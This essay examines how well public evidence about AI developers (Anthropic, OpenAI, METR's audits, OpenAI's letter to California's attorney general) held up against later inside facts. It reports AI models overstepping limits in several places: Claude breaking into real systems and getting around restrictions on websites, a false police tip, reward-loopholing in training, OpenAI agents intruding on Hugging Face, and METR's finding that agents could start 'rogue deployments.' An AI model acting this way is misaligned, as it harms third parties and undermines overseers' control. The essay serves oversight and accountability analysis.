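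An outsider who believed Anthropic's overall rating was therefore probably right. But one who believed it because of the monitoring was right for a bad reason and would likely be wrong later. If the models are safe only because they are weak, the next model may not be safe, whereas good monitoring would give some protection against that model too.

This review was light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage. Anthropic did neither, and METR made minor changes in response to its comments without altering any conclusions. The veto still matters to readers because, if Anthropic had used it, the public might never have seen METR's doubts.

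### How fast was Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR had much better access for its next project. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own AI research. If each model helps to build the next one, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than outsiders expect. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and they interviewed researchers.

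In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

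The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was compatible with the figure of 1.97, but few people who read it would guess that number. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought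 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Many independent experts had expected less acceleration than METR found. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. These estimates may not all measure the same thing, but Anthropic's was the closest to METR's assessment.

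The experts' main problem was that they could see only released models. Those models made it reasonable to conclude that Anthropic had made one big jump and then continued at its old pace. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in the Indian Express, noted that Anthropic had trained three more models between July and October without releasing them. When METR included recent internal models, the lasting change in pace became much easier to see.

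METR's own estimate is also uncertain. The test scores alone suggest a rate about 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable assumptions about the tests' difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. In informal polls, company staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

Readers can't do much to check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap"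 for going faster. The second reason is a good one, because faster competitors would increase the risk METR was studying. But outsiders can't easily tell how many of the redactions it justified and how many only protected the business.

### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally, instead of reviewing a single model at its release. A company can use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it, so reviews tied to releases may come too late.

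Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. Each also gave METR private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with that company on which private facts could be made public, and then wrote the joint report.

METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to stop. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe was low, but anyone who took that claim to mean developers had their agents firmly under control would have been too optimistic. METR also expected the problem to grow substantially within months. That July, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging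 Face.

METR states at the start of the report that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Without this statement, readers couldn't tell whether a redacted paragraph hid a trade secret or the worst finding in the report. Readers who trust METR can rule out the second possibility.

METR openly described what it had conceded to get this access. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot without the public knowing. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant, and some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

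The analyst therefore can't use the pilot to decide whether OpenAI is more careful than Meta. She also can't hold xAI's absence against it, because xAI may have refused, joined and left, or never received an invitation. She can give the four participants a little credit for staying to the end.

### OpenAI's letter to the attorney general

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control, and headlines presented this as a substantial change of plan. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers sent California's attorney general a 13-page letter, which Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* made public.

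The letter confirmed that the nonprofit's board would be able to fire the new company's directors, answering a question Bloomberg had raised. But those directors would have to balance shareholders' interests against the mission, whereas the existing operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. The nonprofit would also have "access to" the company's technology, which suggests that the nonprofit might no longer own it. So the headlines had been too favorable to OpenAI, but critics who expected the nonprofit to lose all its power were also wrong. The October 2025 agreement restored the mission's priority for safety and security decisions.

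The letter also seemed to conflict with a press report. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of the company's unusual structure. Bloomberg had reported that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than OpenAI wanted to accept. Both could be true if many investors declined and the rest offered large amounts. OpenAI had a reason to stress the refusals to an official who could block its restructuring, so the letter may be one-sided even though it is inside information.

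OpenAI's lawyers overstated their case on another point. They told the attorney general there was "zero support" for critics' suggestion that the employees who signed a 2023 letter supporting Sam Altman were protecting their shares. But a former employee who had signed told Obsolete that staff were in the middle of selling shares at the time, with "millions of dollars on the line". We can't tell from one anonymous account why hundreds of colleagues signed, but it clearly gives the critics' suggestion some support.

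Sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has tested other press accounts. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an extract from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. The extract said that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had sent independent directors documents about Altman's alleged dishonesty before the dismissal, with evidence largely from Mira Murati. In a deposition that October, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo and that most of its screenshots came from Murati. He also said he had fully believed what she told him. Hagey was right about the memo, but the deposition doesn't prove that every accusation in it was true.

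The same lawsuit produced evidence in OpenAI's favour. Zico Kolter testified under oath that his safety committee had delayed releases. This counts against the view of Obsolete's source, who had called the idea that the board could act as an independent check on Altman "a joke".

Inside testimony can also confirm what a careful reader might have found in a published document. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Thezvi thought serious problems were already obvious from the system card for Astra, whose lead writer was Robinson. But Thezvi wrote this after the resignation, when the warning signs were easier to see.

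### Incidents that came out late

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, as ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026) ("Anthropic strengthens safety measures after Claude's 'deviations'") recounts.

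The count of three was too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, from January. METR's involvement thus improved the public record before METR had published anything about the incidents.

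Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two surveys by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of animals found in both. Here that gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that Anthropic found every incident. But the formula assumes that the searches were independent, and AI agents did much of the reading in both. An incident that was hard to spot in the first search would probably have been hard to spot in the second.

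In September, Anthropic wrote that the larger search had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". On 9 October, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, so the two statements are compatible. But someone who overlooked the words "similar or worse" in September would have been surprised in October.

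Fortune and The Business Times described one of these cases, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins also changed. According to thezvi, the company walked back its letter to Congress, which had blamed a misconfigured test. Its analysis of 31 August also cited the models' own behaviour, finding that Claude had interpreted evidence to fit what it already believed and had pursued its goal recklessly.

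That analysis reported other past events, some to Anthropic's credit. In February the company found signs that a model in training was exploiting loopholes to earn rewards, and it threw away three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks in use. Outsiders had not known that so many tasks were faulty or that the company would interrupt its work to repair them.

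The Hugging Face intrusion was already public in July when OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee speaking only for himself, later argued that it followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. No court has ruled on the allegation, but it suggests that the public knew of only a small share of such events.

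If an AI agent breaks into an organisation's system, that organisation doesn't need the developer's permission to talk about it. An analyst looking for incidents should therefore check for statements from organisations such as Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police, as well as the developers' reports. She should also treat a developer's first count of incidents as a minimum.

### Which public evidence was a good guide?

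Outsiders can also be too harsh. The 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored developers on what researchers could find in public, and the average was 37 out of 100. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had 14 developers report on the same 100 indicators themselves. The average rose to 58, and developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

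If each of those indicators earned a point, the average score based on the public record alone would have been about 41. So anyone who took a company's silence on a topic to mean it had nothing to report would often have been wrong, at least if the companies' own accounts were accurate.

| Public evidence | What it suggested | What came out later | How good a guide was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | Low risk of catastrophe | METR agreed after seeing private material | Good |
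| Tests of released models | No lasting change in Anthropic's pace | Unreleased models pointed to about double the pace | Poor |
| Anthropic's account of its safeguards | Adequate monitoring | Withheld examples of weaker monitoring | Too optimistic |
| Anthropic's statements that its research was speeding up | A large speed-up | METR's estimate of about double | Good, but slightly low |
| Anthropic's first count of break-ins | Three | A fourth | Too low |
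| Reporting on Sutskever's memo | Senior colleagues had documented complaints about Altman | Sutskever confirmed it under oath | Good |
| Gaps in published information | Companies had nothing to disclose | New information on 16.6 indicators each | Too pessimistic |

Companies' reassurances held up less well than their admissions. Anthropic's warnings about acceleration proved more accurate than experts' forecasts, though the experts had reason to discount them because a developer that talks about how fast it is moving is partly advertising. Tests of released models were useful for judging those models but misleading about what was happening inside the company. The reporting on the memo probably held up because it described specific documents, which a witness could later confirm or deny.

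Seven comparisons are too few to establish any of this, and they are not a random sample, because inside facts become public only when someone wants them to or can't prevent it. Suppose inside facts are equally likely to be better or worse than outsiders believe, but the worse ones have a 30% chance of coming out and the better ones only 10%. Three-quarters of the surprises would then be bad, even though outsiders had not been too trusting on average.

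Most of the comparisons also concern Anthropic, partly because it gave METR inside access. A company that shares no internal records will face fewer embarrassing corrections, however wrong the public picture of it is. The table therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is less honest than its competitors.

### What an auditor can vouch for

An outside auditor can help the public learn from confidential facts without publishing them. The auditor reads the evidence under a promise of secrecy, then publishes a conclusion and an account of what it saw. Readers must then trust the auditor's word instead of the company's.

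How much the auditor's word is worth depends on how likely it would be to give a bad company a good report. Suppose that an auditor reports low risk for 95% of companies where the risk really is low. If it has good access and would wrongly clear only 20% of dangerous companies, its approval raises the probability of low risk from 50% to 83%. If it sees so little that it would clear 80% of dangerous companies, its approval raises the probability only to 54%. (These percentages are invented.)

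In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for every leading developer to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose any redactions and limits on their access.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's own terms, announced the next day. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what they cover. Earlier that week,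 Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Readers still have to trust that the evaluators saw what mattered. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests during the study of its research speed. Such refusals could affect the result, because METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

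It helps if the auditor picks what to examine. If 10% of a company's test records contain a serious problem, an auditor who reads 30 records chosen at random has about a 4% chance of missing every record with a problem. If the company chooses the 30, the auditor may see no problems.

Readers also have to trust the auditor's independence. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant generally couldn't audit someone she had dated or lived with, and Gyges thought similar rules would probably require METR to withdraw. Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, whereas a bank can't revoke its supervisors' authority.

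In METR's defence, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also evaluated Chinese models without their developers' involvement. The best evidence of its independence is that it published the finding about Anthropic's understated acceleration two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. But METR admits that its need for good relations with companies influenced the design of its four-company pilot and some smaller decisions, so its judgements may be somewhat lenient.

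For the study of research speed, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Such a table shows where the conclusion depends on hidden facts, but it doesn't let anyone check the conclusion. A regulator could check it by reading the redacted parts, or by sending in a second team to see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

These arrangements give the pension fund analyst some evidence about her question. Anthropic gave METR 11 weeks for one study, compared with the four days SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra. But METR's reviews of the August risk report came out two to three months after the report, so they didn't test whether Anthropic would delay a launch because of bad findings.

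She may also have trouble finding out how much time an auditor had. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) places the evaluation timelines of unreleased models in its most restricted category, so she would have to wait until the model is public. Even then, the terms of access might prevent an auditor from telling the public that it had too little time. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest, where SecureBio started, need the company's approval to publish. She should therefore ask every signer of the White House accord whether its auditor can publish without permission.
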